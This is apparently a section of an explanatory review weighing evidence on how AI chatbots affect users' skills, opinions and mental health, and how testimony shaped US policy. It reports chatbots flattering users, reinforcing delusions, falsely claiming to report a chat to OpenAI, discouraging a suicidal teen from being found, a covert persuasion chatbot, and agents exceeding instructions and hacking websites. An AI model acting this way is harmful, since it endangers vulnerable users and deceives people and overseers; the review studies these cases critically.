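A user who hands a task to AI may never learn to do it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who had to learn Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

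The AI group scored 17 per cent lower, or about two grade points, and was not significantly faster. Some members spent more than 30 per cent of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
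| Asked for code together with explanations | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
| Handed over all the coding | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started alone, then handed over more and more | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 31 min | 24% |

About 26 people were spread over six patterns, so each average comes from only a few people, who also chose their own pattern. Those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. The randomized comparison is stronger evidence. It supports people's reports that they finish things with AI without understanding them, but not claims that AI took away an ability they had, because nobody in the study knew Trio beforehand.

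*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on skills that most adults already have. The researchers recruited 1,222 Americans online and gave them fraction problems or reading questions. Half or slightly more had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which would give the correct answer to anyone who typed "answer?". The researchers then removed GPT-5 without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. People could skip any problem, and there was no penalty for skipping or for a wrong answer.

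| Last three problems | People analysed | Solved: after AI / never had AI | Skipped: after AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment overstates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could pass by copying answers even if they couldn't do fractions. The researchers dropped only 6 of 191 people from the AI group, for this or for failing an attention check, compared with 43 of 163 from the other group. In the second experiment, they replaced this rule with a short test taken before anyone had AI, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to six. The difference in skipping was no longer significant, but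 it reappeared in the reading experiment, so the evidence that AI makes people give up sooner is suggestive but inconsistent.

People who had no AI also got more practice, which could explain part of the gap even if AI users lost no ability. But in the second experiment, the AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers (61 per cent) scored 11 points lower than on their own earlier test, while the scores of people who never had AI stayed level. That looks more like a real decline in ability, though it may have been brief. Annoyance at losing the assistant could also have lowered their scores.

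The same experiment shows why comparing types of user is risky. People who had AI available but said they hadn't used it solved 89 per cent of the last problems, compared with 77 per cent in the group that never had it. Having an AI they didn't use is unlikely to have improved their arithmetic, so they were probably more able or more motivated, although the early test had not shown a significant difference. Some of the poor performance of those who asked the AI for answers may likewise be due to lower ability or motivation.

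These self-reports were fairly accurate. Of the 37 people who said they had not used the assistant, 31 had sent it no messages. They were describing what they had done in the previous 15 minutes.

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would have lasted until the next day. They cite two trials that make a longer-lasting effect more plausible. In one, high school students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 later did worse without it, though a version designed to tutor them reduced the harm. In the other, undergraduates who had used AI for coursework did worse on a later test.

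### Losing a skill one already had

The study that comes closest to claiming lost skill is not an experiment. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish hospital centres that had introduced AI to help spot growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent.

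This evidence is valuable because the doctors were skilled people doing their real work, and the researchers counted what the doctors found instead of asking how sharp they felt. It has the weakness Holland identified in comparing people with their earlier selves. Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with AI, and the patients, the workload or the choice of which examinations to do without AI may have changed over those months. The confidence interval, a fall of 1.6 to 10.5 points, accounts only for chance. A comparison with similar hospitals that had not yet introduced AI over the same months would have helped separate AI's effect from these other changes.

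Data from schools cover a longer period but have similar problems. *PAUSE* cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions recorded over ten years in a tutoring program. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they had retained. Other things in students' lives also changed over that decade, but the drop in study time on those particular problems points towards AI, since a general loss of motivation should have affected the other problems too.

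### A chatbot with an agenda

Some users suspect that AI is gradually changing what they think. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested an extreme case, a chatbot secretly instructed to change users' minds. The researchers built their own chatbot service, let voters from three American states get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions for eight weeks. The covert version argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Everyone else used an ordinary version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

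Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On whether to pay everyone $1,500 a month, opinion shifted by 1 percentage point with covert persuasion and 21 points with the open conversation. The true effect of the covert persuasion on that question could easily be zero (confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7 points).

The main obstacle was that a basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention of it, so the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home page. Even then, 40 per cent of the covert group never saw a mention, and the chatbot raised the policy in about 3.4 per cent of conversations.

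Repeated persuasion did not seem to have a larger effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested they would give the chatbot many openings went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those expected to give it few, but their opinions moved no further. The effect was larger among people who had given the chatbot an opening within a day of the final survey (0.099 standard deviations) than among those who had done so within a week (0.059). These groups depended on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the influence seems more likely to fade than to build up.

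Participants in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and were less keen to keep using it. Because participants didn't know which version they had, these reports were somewhat informative. But the difference was far too small to tell from one person's suspicion whether her chatbot had secret instructions.

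The trial is good evidence that a company could not easily shift its users' views on a policy by slipping arguments into everyday chats. It is weaker evidence about influence on subjects that users raise themselves every day, such as a marriage or a grievance at work, because these give a chatbot far more openings than an occasional mention of the economy. Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test in which they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that presented social media favourably moved opinion by 0.168 standard deviations more than a balanced one did, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later.

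The covert chatbot also disagreed with its users. Eight weeks with a chatbot that mostly agrees, like those in the delusional spirals that Moore and colleagues studied, might have quite different effects.

### Developers who would not work without AI

An experiment on long-term AI use needs some people to go without AI, and that is becoming harder to arrange. In METR's first trial with developers, tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first trial (METR, 2026). As before, the developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one.

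With AI, tasks took 18 per cent less time among the ten returning developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less among the 47 new ones (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). METR judged the data unreliable and thought the true gain was probably larger. Taken at face value, the results suggest that AI had gone from slowing experienced programmers down to perhaps speeding them up a little.

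Some developers declined to take part in METR's experiment because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Among developers who did take part, between 30 and 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

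Suppose a developer has ten tasks. The first eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with AI. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64 per cent. If he submits only the first eight to the trial, it will show no time saving.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they abandoned the slowest tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it was. Developers who ran several AI agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was running, struggled to say how long a task had taken.

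The developers' own estimates can't make up for this. Some reported very large gains, but METR's first trial had shown how wrong such estimates can be. For late 2025, the experiment's figure is probably too low, and those in first-person reports may be too high.

METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and fixed tasks that developers can't pick. It could also assign each developer to use AI for either all tasks or none. That would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them would probably refuse to take part.

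The refusals are themselves some evidence about dependence. A developer who turns down paid work on projects of his own choosing, because half of it would be without AI, has shown a strong preference through his actions. One developer compared going back to the old way of working to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. But preferring to work with AI doesn't mean a developer has lost the ability to work without it. The trial didn't test whether these developers had become worse at programming alone or had just come to find it slow and tedious.

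### How users' claims compare with the evidence

| What users say | Closest evidence | How it bears on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't remember what I wrote with AI" | Kosmyna and colleagues | Supports it when people don't expect a test |
| "I get things done but don't learn" | Shen and Tamkin | Supports it for a first encounter with a new skill |
| "I give up sooner" | Liu and colleagues | Partly supports it, for the minutes after losing AI |
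| "I've lost a skill I had" | Budzyń and colleagues | Suggestive, but not from an experiment |
| "I can't work without it" | METR | Shows reluctance; inability is untested |
| "It has made me lonelier" | Fang and colleagues | Untested, as everyone used a chatbot |
| "It is slowly changing my opinions" | Velez and colleagues | Mostly contradicts it for one policy; untested for personal matters |

Even when an experiment supports a first-person claim, the claim is usually broader than the finding. Travis, who feared that he was "getting dumb", was talking about his mind in general after long use, which a quiz on a code library doesn't measure. Rani and colleagues' month-long study of fake news and the eight-day comparison of ChatGPT with Google can't settle whether such a decline happens either.

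The biggest limitation is that most of these studies involve little AI use. Participants in the essay experiment spent at most an hour writing with ChatGPT before the fourth session, although people often describe the experiment as lasting four months. The heaviest user in the MIT and OpenAI trial averaged about 28 minutes a day, or 13 hours over four weeks. VandeHei, at one to two hours a day, would exceed that total within two weeks. Ten-minute experiments cannot show whether the effects they find would build up over a year or disappear as people learn when to rely on AI.

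Trials of this size also cannot detect rare harms. At the rate Jongsma and colleagues estimated, a group of 981 people would have about 0.02 new cases of psychotic disorder in four weeks. Even if chatbots made this ten times as likely, the trial would most likely have seen no cases, so its results cannot show whether chatbots cause psychosis in a few people.

The essay writers and the programmers learning Trio used GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. With a better model, a learner has fewer mistakes to catch and could have even less to do, but the model may also teach better. The choice of model probably affected the finding that AI saved the Trio learners no time, but it probably matters little to the basic finding that people learn less when something else does the work.

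Some of the outcomes are themselves first-person reports. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, participants rated their own loneliness and emotional dependence, and random assignment doesn't stop people from rating themselves by what they expect AI to do to them. Random assignment helps with this problem only if the groups being compared have the same expectations, as they largely did in the covert persuasion trial.

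Fan (2026) argues in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that existing measurements can't tell whether AI is eroding people's ability to acquire skills. Usage records cover large numbers of people but don't show what they can do alone, while experiments test that directly but only in narrow settings. Fan proposes linking the two by having people agree to share their usage records and take regular tests without AI, while researchers vary whether the AI gives them answers, hints or feedback. This could work over months without requiring anyone to give up AI, so it might avoid METR's recruitment problem. It would show which kind of help leaves people more capable, but not how they would have done if they hadn't used AI.

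## When can one person's case show that AI was the cause?

Doctors can sometimes reasonably conclude from a single patient that a drug caused an illness, even though experiments usually need many people. The same reasoning applies to someone who credits or blames AI for a change in herself, and it helps identify which details would make her account convincing.

### When doctors trust a single case

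Case reports, which describe one patient, rank near the bottom of medicine's hierarchy of evidence. Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, argues that they are nonetheless very good at detecting new diseases and unexpected side effects. He cites a review of 47 anecdotal reports of side effects, 35 of which further investigation showed to be clearly correct. Regulators rely on such reports too. According to *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (2016), case reports formed part of the evidence for 71 per cent of the withdrawals, although the share has fallen to 35 per cent since 2000.

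A single report can also mislead people for a long time. In 1888, a doctor described a young pregnant woman with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow, and pregnancy has been on the list of possible causes ever since. Vandenbroucke explains that researchers questioned the link more than a century later, partly because several patients did not improve when their pregnancies ended and did not fall ill again in later ones.

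Some anecdotes are enough to show that a drug caused harm. Aronson and Hauben (2006) describe four kinds in *Anecdotes that provide definitive evidence*, all of which depend on a physical link between the drug and the harm. For example, a urinary stone made almost entirely of the drug triamterene could not have formed without it, whereas a stone containing only a little triamterene might have. The other kinds are an injury whose location or pattern points to the drug, damage that a physical or chemical test can confirm, and an infection with the same microbe that was in the product.

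A chatbot leaves a written record. If a woman's message to her husband matches a draft in her chat log word for word, the log shows where the wording came from, but not whether the message ended the marriage. *His psychosis was a mystery—until doctors learned about ChatGPT's health advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who arrived at a Seattle hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. Doctors diagnosed bromide poisoning, which explained his psychosis, but the link between ChatGPT and his taking bromide rested on his own account, not physical evidence.

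An effect can also be convincing because it is large and fast. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, describe a child with a plastic bead stuck in one nostril. The mother blocked the other nostril and blew into the child's mouth, and the bead came out. To measure how far such an effect stands out, they compare two rates:

rate ratio = rate of change during treatment ÷ rate of change before it

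If the bead had been stuck for two hours, it would have gone 720 ten-second periods without moving before the one in which it came out. Counting half a removal in those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a ratio of 1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 720) = 1,440. Glasziou and colleagues suggest that a ratio above 10 very probably reflects a real effect, even if other causes contributed to it.

Some benefits of AI would pass this test. The mute office worker in Ukraine who built a text-to-speech tool with Claude could presumably use it to talk to friends as soon as it worked. If the worker had been unable to do so for years, nobody would need a control group to see that the tool helped. Showing that it was better than other text-to-speech tools would take a proper comparison.

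### How doctors judge a suspected drug reaction

Most suspected side effects are less dramatic and harder to trace, so drug-safety specialists use checklists. *A method for estimating the probability of adverse drug reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981) introduced a well-known checklist of ten questions. The table paraphrases a later version, the *Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale*. An answer of "don't know" scores zero.

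| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Are there conclusive earlier reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped or took an antidote? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 |
| Did it return when the patient took a placebo? | −1 | +1 |
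| Did tests find a toxic level of the drug? | +1 | 0 |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 |
| Had the patient reacted similarly to such a drug before? | +1 | 0 |
| Did objective evidence confirm the reaction? | +1 | 0 |

A total of 9 or more means the drug definitely caused the reaction, 5 to 8 that it probably did, 1 to 4 that it possibly did, and 0 or less that its role is doubtful. When six doctors and pharmacists judged 63 published cases without the scale, any two of them agreed about half the time. With the scale, they agreed 83 to 92 per cent of the time. They disagreed most about whether something else could have caused the reaction.

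Whether other causes have been ruled out can change the verdict by itself. *Cycloserine-Induced Psychosis in a Multidrug-Resistant Tuberculosis Patient in Jeddah, Saudi Arabia* (2026) gives its case a score of 4, or "possible", and notes that the score would have been 7, or "probable", if the patient's other drugs had been ruled out.

The World Health Organization's scale uses categories instead of points. A reaction is rated no higher than "possible" if a disease or another drug could explain it equally well. It is "probable" if other causes are unlikely and the patient's response to stopping the drug makes clinical sense. To be rated "certain", a reaction must also be specific and recognisable, and it should normally return when the patient restarts the drug. UMC, a drug-monitoring centre in Uppsala that helped develop the scale, cautions that such scales reduce disagreement but cannot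 prove that a drug caused an event.

For drug-induced mania, *From Pharmacological Trigger to Manic State* (2026) ranks timing as the weakest evidence and the return of mania when the drug is restarted as the strongest. Recovery after stopping the drug means little if the patient also took an antipsychotic, which could have ended the mania. In one example, people with Parkinson's disease became mildly manic and recovered as doctors switched electrical stimulation between nearby contacts in the brain, so coincidence would be a poor explanation.

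### A system to "think for me"

*When the Loop Closes* (Cheng and Song, 2026) describes a case in which the user, Cheng, also designed the system and was the paper's first author. Between 1 and 4 February 2026, Cheng wrote a long set of instructions that turned a commercial chatbot into an aid for regulating thoughts and emotions, which the paper calls System A. It had an analytical mode, an emotional mode and a mode for reflecting on the system itself. One file described Cheng's values, self-image and attachments, and the instructions told the chatbot to use it only in emotional mode.

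Cheng finished the system after working overnight, and at 07:50 on 4 February told a friend that it "can think for me". The next day, Cheng asked another contact, Giovanni, for advice that did not come from an AI. On 6 February, during a screen-sharing session, Valentino noticed that Cheng had stopped answering and was typing Valentino's words into the chatbot. Valentino (like Giovanni, a pseudonym) at first thought this was a demonstration. The same day, Giovanni sent four criticisms. Cheng wrote a new file for the system, had the system write a reply, and sent it without saying where it came from. Giovanni noticed a "bot quality" in the reply. Cheng confessed to Giovanni the next morning, after taking 200 mg of the antipsychotic quetiapine and sleeping.

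The timing is well documented because it comes from dated messages, not memory. The screen-sharing session began almost 52 hours after the message announcing the system, not 48 as the paper says, but the difference hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the wording of that first message shows Cheng already looking forward to handing over thinking, before the system had had much time to change anyone. Cheng and Song accept that this aim probably came before the system was finished, so System A may have given Cheng a way to act on an existing wish.

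The two observers' accounts make it much more believable that Cheng deferred to the chatbot. Neither observer had been told what to look for, and Giovanni sensed something odd before hearing the explanation. Valentino later became the paper's co-author, but reportedly took no part in its theoretical framing. But even a completely independent witness could not have seen what caused Cheng's behavior.

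Cheng has bipolar I disorder, which involves episodes of mania, and had just gone a night without sleep. Cheng and Song call a mild manic episode the main alternative explanation and say they cannot exclude it. They argue that it would be unusual after five years without a recurrence, but the record they cite for those years dates from 2022. Even if the five years are correct, they don't show that System A was the cause. Five years contain about 913 two-day periods, so the rate ratio for an episode in the first two days with System A would be about 1,826. But the sleepless night fell just before those two days, and the ratio cannot separate its effect from the system's. Bipolar disorder also comes in episodes, unlike a bead stuck in a nostril, which stays there until someone removes it.

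Cheng's recovery is hard to interpret for a similar reason, because the interruption, the antipsychotic and the sleep came close together. Cheng and Song note that the timing of the recovery fitted quetiapine's onset of action better than the natural course of mania, but that could equally mean quetiapine ended a manic episode. They also write that the changes "ceased immediately" when someone interrupted Cheng, but in their own timeline Cheng returned to System A on 8 and 10 February, and Valentino still noticed AI-like phrasing on 9 and 10 February.

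Cheng's returns to System A accidentally tested whether the problem would come back. If System A had caused the collapse by itself, using it again should have brought back the deference. Instead, Cheng reports enjoying tormenting the chatbot in the last session and then getting bored with it. This suggests that Cheng's condition on 6 February mattered, but the paper gives too little detail about the returns to be sure.

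The redesigned System B required Cheng to delete the conversation and start a new one to change modes, so the personal file could not influence the other modes. Cheng and Song report no similar collapse with System B and treat the comparison with the earlier system as one made under identical conditions. But by then Cheng had slept, taken quetiapine and learned what could go wrong. The only use of System B they document is drafting one email.

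Naranjo's scale was made for drugs, but applying it to this case shows where the evidence is weak. The case gets two points for timing, one for improvement after stopping and one for objective evidence, and loses one for other possible causes. If the result of restarting counts as unknown, the total is 3, or "possible", which is also the result on the WHO scale. Someone who dismissed the bipolar disorder and the lost sleep as causes would get a Naranjo score of 6, or "probable".

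Cheng and Song grade their own claims, which few writers of first-person reports do. They are most confident that telling a chatbot to ignore a text cannot fully isolate it. A language model decides how much weight to give each piece of text in the conversation with a formula of this form:

weight of one piece = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all the pieces

Because e^(score) is never zero, the personal file always had some weight. But that weight could have been too small to make any difference, so the formula cannot show that the file changed Cheng's behaviour. The paper rates the evidence about Cheng's behaviour as medium and does not claim that other users would collapse in 48 hours. But its conclusion describes the case as showing which conditions are "sufficient" to cause such a failure in a prepared user, and one case with an unresolved rival explanation cannot establish that.

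### A patient with chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a more conventional clinical case. Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional, had never been psychotic. She took a stimulant, methylphenidate, for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. After losing a lot of sleep while on call, she began using GPT-4o and asked it whether her dead brother had left behind an AI version of himself. ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace him, but also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Hours after a second sleepless night, she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

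Doctors paused the methylphenidate and gave her antipsychotics, and she recovered within a week. Her outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the methylphenidate, and she went back to using ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep while travelling, she became psychotic again.

On Naranjo's scale, ChatGPT scores 5, or "probable": two points for timing, one for improvement, two for the return of symptoms and one for objective evidence, minus one for other possible causes. Naranjo and colleagues advise scoring every suspected cause and attributing the reaction to the one with the highest total. Methylphenidate scores 6, because it gets the same points plus one for earlier reports of stimulants causing psychosis. ChatGPT's score is high mainly because the scale gives full points for the return of symptoms, even though several other things had also changed. On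 the WHO scale, the case is only "possible".

The chat logs, unlike the scores, show that Ms. A introduced the idea about her brother herself and that ChatGPT both questioned and encouraged it. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped to form her delusions before her first admission. That is plausible, but, as with the 19 analysed chat histories, the messages cannot show whether she would have become psychotic without them. By her second episode, ChatGPT had been upgraded. She found it "much harder to manipulate", and her delusions arose largely without its encouragement. Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that this supports a more coincidental role for the chatbot.

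Their case is better evidence than Cheng's about the exchanges between the user and the chatbot, because clinicians read the conversations. Cheng and Song list messages to friends, the system's files and the observers' accounts among their data, but not the conversations with System A. Both cases share a basic weakness, however, in that sleep loss came first and the person took an antipsychotic before recovering.

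More cases would help if they left fewer other explanations for the patient's illness and recovery. According to UMC's *Clinical assessment*, identifying a new drug risk typically takes more than one report. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, add the case of a man whose mania they attribute to several interacting factors, of which the chatbot was not the main one. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026) identified 28 patients with "AI psychosis" in the records of 215,712 people. The most useful cases would be patients who had slept normally, took no stimulants and recovered without an antipsychotic once they stopped using the chatbot.

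### Why slow changes are harder to judge

Cheng's and Ms. A's crises have dates, but the Axios reporter Harder could not name the day when learning began to feel heavier. Most people who say that AI has dulled them are in the same position. Without a clear starting point, they cannot give a good answer to even the easiest question on Naranjo's scale.

Stopping AI use is also less informative. A worn-down skill may not come back after a month without AI, so if it doesn't improve, the cause of the decline could be either AI or ageing. Improvement would be ambiguous too, because people who give up AI often make other changes, such as taking a holiday or moving to a less demanding job.

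Slow effects are usually small compared with the ordinary ups and downs of a person's life. Glasziou and colleagues warn that individual cases mislead when a condition fluctuates, and concentration can change from one afternoon to the next. They cite hormone replacement therapy and beta carotene, where non-randomised evidence misled doctors about effects of roughly twofold. Marta, the invented analyst, lost 6 points out of 70 in a year. Other people are unlikely to notice the pattern, because poor concentration is very common and, as Vandenbroucke explains, doctors rarely spot a small increase in the risk of a common condition.

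### An experiment on oneself

A user who is willing to stop and resume using AI several times can get better evidence from an n-of-1 trial, in which one person alternates between working with and without AI, ideally in random order. Mike Judge, a programmer, tried a version of this in 2025. He estimated how long each task would take by hand, flipped a coin to decide whether to use AI, and timed himself. Kling's *AI and Software Productivity* quotes his conclusion after six weeks that he would need another four months of data to tell whether AI was speeding him up or slowing him down. jmason.ie's *Where's the Shovelware?* (2025) quotes his interim result, a median slowdown of 21 per cent. That is close to the 19 per cent slowdown in METR's first trial, but chance could easily have produced Judge's result.

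Testing for changes in thinking requires comparing longer periods than single tasks. Suppose Marta suspects that using a chatbot all week makes her less careful when she reasons alone. She plans six pairs of weeks. In each pair, she uses AI normally for one week and not at all for the other, and she flips a coin to decide which comes first. Every Friday, she reads an unfamiliar business proposal without AI and writes down her objections. A friend has chosen 12 proposals of similar difficulty and put them in random order. At the end, a colleague scores all 12 lists without knowing which week each came from.

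Marta predicts that she will do better in the weeks without AI. If AI makes no difference to her scores, and there are no ties, each pair has an even chance of coming out that way. The chance that all six will is:

(1/2)⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6 per cent

If all six pairs matched her prediction, that would therefore be fairly strong evidence that something about the AI weeks affected her, provided she wrote down the prediction and chose her measure beforehand. If she would have accepted all six pairs agreeing in either direction, the probability of such a result by chance doubles to 1 in 32. If she tracked ten unrelated measures and reported whichever one gave six out of six, it rises to about 15 per cent. At least five matching pairs out of six would be much weaker evidence, since chance alone produces that 11 per cent of the time.

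The coin flip makes a gradual change equally likely to favour either week in a pair. If the AI week always came first and her baby slept a little better every week, the week without AI would look better in all six pairs even if the chatbot had no effect.

The trial could easily miss a real effect, so a mixed result would not show that AI is harmless. Even if going without AI improves her work enough to make it better than her work with AI in 80 per cent of pairs, the chance of this happening in all six is only 26 per cent (0.8⁶). She could learn more by also comparing the sizes of the differences, or by running more pairs.

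Another difficulty is carry-over, when one week affects the next. If a week of AI use leaves Marta careless for ten days, some of the harm will show up in her week without it, making the two weeks look more alike than they should. She could leave a gap between weeks, but no gap would be long enough to undo a permanent loss. If three years of chatbot use have already weakened her reasoning, the loss will be present in all 12 weeks, and comparing them cannot reveal it. The trial can measure only how AI use in a given week affects her thinking that week.

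Giving up AI can have effects of its own. Marta might do badly on the first few Fridays without it because she is tired from doing everything by hand, which would make AI look helpful. If she sleeps more in the weeks with AI because she finishes work earlier, that is a real effect of using it, but not the effect on her thinking she had in mind. Notes on her hours and sleep would help her interpret the result.

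Blind scoring keeps the colleague's opinions about AI out of the results, and because Marta writes without AI every Friday, the style of her answers won't reveal whether she used the chatbot that week. But Marta always knows, so she might try harder in the weeks when she thinks her mind is sharper. Aronson and Hauben note that restarting a drug is better evidence when the patient doesn't know about it, or when a placebo provides a comparison. Neither is possible for Marta, so even if every comparison pointed the same way, the results could partly reflect what she believes about AI.

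Her result would apply to her, her job, the chatbot she used and the proposals she read. A colleague who uses the same chatbot to argue against his own ideas might get the opposite result. If a hundred users each repeated the same trial enough times, researchers could estimate how much the effect varies between people.

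## How have first-person reports shaped AI safety work and law?

Since 2025, accounts from users and their families have contributed to hearings, lawsuits, laws and changes to ChatGPT. AI companies have also treated their own employees' accounts of working with AI as safety evidence. Chat logs and medical records later confirmed some of what users and families said, but seldom the claim that AI was the cause. A senator who has just heard from a father whose son died, or a company deciding whether to release a model, usually has to act on weaker evidence than Marta could gather in twelve weeks of testing whether a chatbot dulls her reasoning.

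### From private chats to public cases

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI said in May that the update had done well in automated tests and that users who tried it had liked it. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to give testers' impressions more weight. The testers were describing behaviour they had just seen, so their reports deserved more trust than most. The users' approval was also a kind of first-person report, and it misled the company.

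During the same spring and summer, newspapers began to print accounts of delusional spirals. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian whose relative was hospitalized after one, founded the Human Line Project to collect such accounts and support the people who gave them. Allan Brooks of Ontario became one of its best-known members. Over three weeks in May, he had come to believe that he and ChatGPT had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics.

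Brooks gave his full transcript to The New York Times, which reported in August that he had asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, then ran automated classifiers on about 200 of ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. The classifiers labelled more than 85 per cent of them as unwavering agreement. Adler also found that ChatGPT had told Brooks it was reporting the conversation to OpenAI, which it couldn't do. The transcript therefore confirmed Brooks's account, but it couldn't show whether he would have developed some other delusion that month without ChatGPT.

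The Human Line Project also helped Moore and colleagues find the 19 people whose logs they analysed. Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026) reports that the researchers want developers to test whether a model encourages spirals before releasing it. Developers might also add filters that detect spirals, although the researchers accept that these could invade users' privacy. The researchers want lawmakers to set rules for what a chatbot must do when a user seems likely to hurt someone. The path from testimony to policy advice is well documented in this case, and most of the advice rests on what the chatbots wrote, which researchers could read directly.

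### Parents in the Senate

On 16 September 2025, a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing on harm from chatbots. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) lists five witnesses: three parents, and one representative each from the children's media group Common Sense Media and the American Psychological Association. None of them appeared as a chatbot user.

One of the parents was Matthew Raine, whose son Adam had died by suicide in April, aged 16. In his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Raine, 2025), he says that the family had not known Adam was suicidal and had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool. They found the conversations on Adam's phone about a week after his death. Raine's most important evidence therefore comes from the chat logs, not from what he had noticed at home. According to his testimony, ChatGPT discouraged Adam from leaving a sign of his plans where his family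 might have seen it and stopped him. Those messages are strong evidence that the chatbot responded dangerously, whatever else contributed to Adam's death.

The numbers in the testimony are weaker evidence. Raine says that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. A count of mentions doesn't distinguish encouragement from advice to call a suicide hotline, and Raine says that ChatGPT gave both. When OpenAI responded to the family's lawsuit in November, it used the same chat history to argue that ChatGPT had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, which could be true even if Raine's count is correct.

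Raine also cites an estimate by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that 1,500 users a week might be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. Altman did not get this figure from chats. He started from about 15,000 suicides a week worldwide and assumed that a tenth of those people used ChatGPT, because about a tenth of the world did:

15,000 × 0.1 = 1,500

This is roughly how many users would die by suicide each week if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. It isn't evidence that ChatGPT causes suicides, or that these people had discussed suicide with it.

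Two days after the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley demanded documents about chatbot policies from Character.AI, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Snap. His letters cite the parents' testimony, according to *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), from his office. Few official actions are so clearly linked to first-person accounts.

The best-known federal inquiry began five days before the hearing, so the hearing can't have prompted it. On 11 September, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children and teenagers. One of its commissioners, Melissa Holyoak, had already called for such a study, according to DLA Piper's *AI companion bots* (2025). The FTC (2025) says it used its power to conduct broad studies that have no specific law-enforcement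 purpose. It also asked how the companies make money from users' attention and what they do with personal information from chats, information that no parent or user could have given the commissioners.

The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into OpenAI and Anthropic, which it confirmed in September 2026. The Associated Press's *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026) reports the investigation alongside companies' disclosures that their AI agents had exceeded instructions and hacked websites. The FTC had subpoenaed both companies by mid-October, according to Washenko's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (2026). The companies' disclosures seem to have contributed more to this investigation than users' accounts did.

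### What the companies changed

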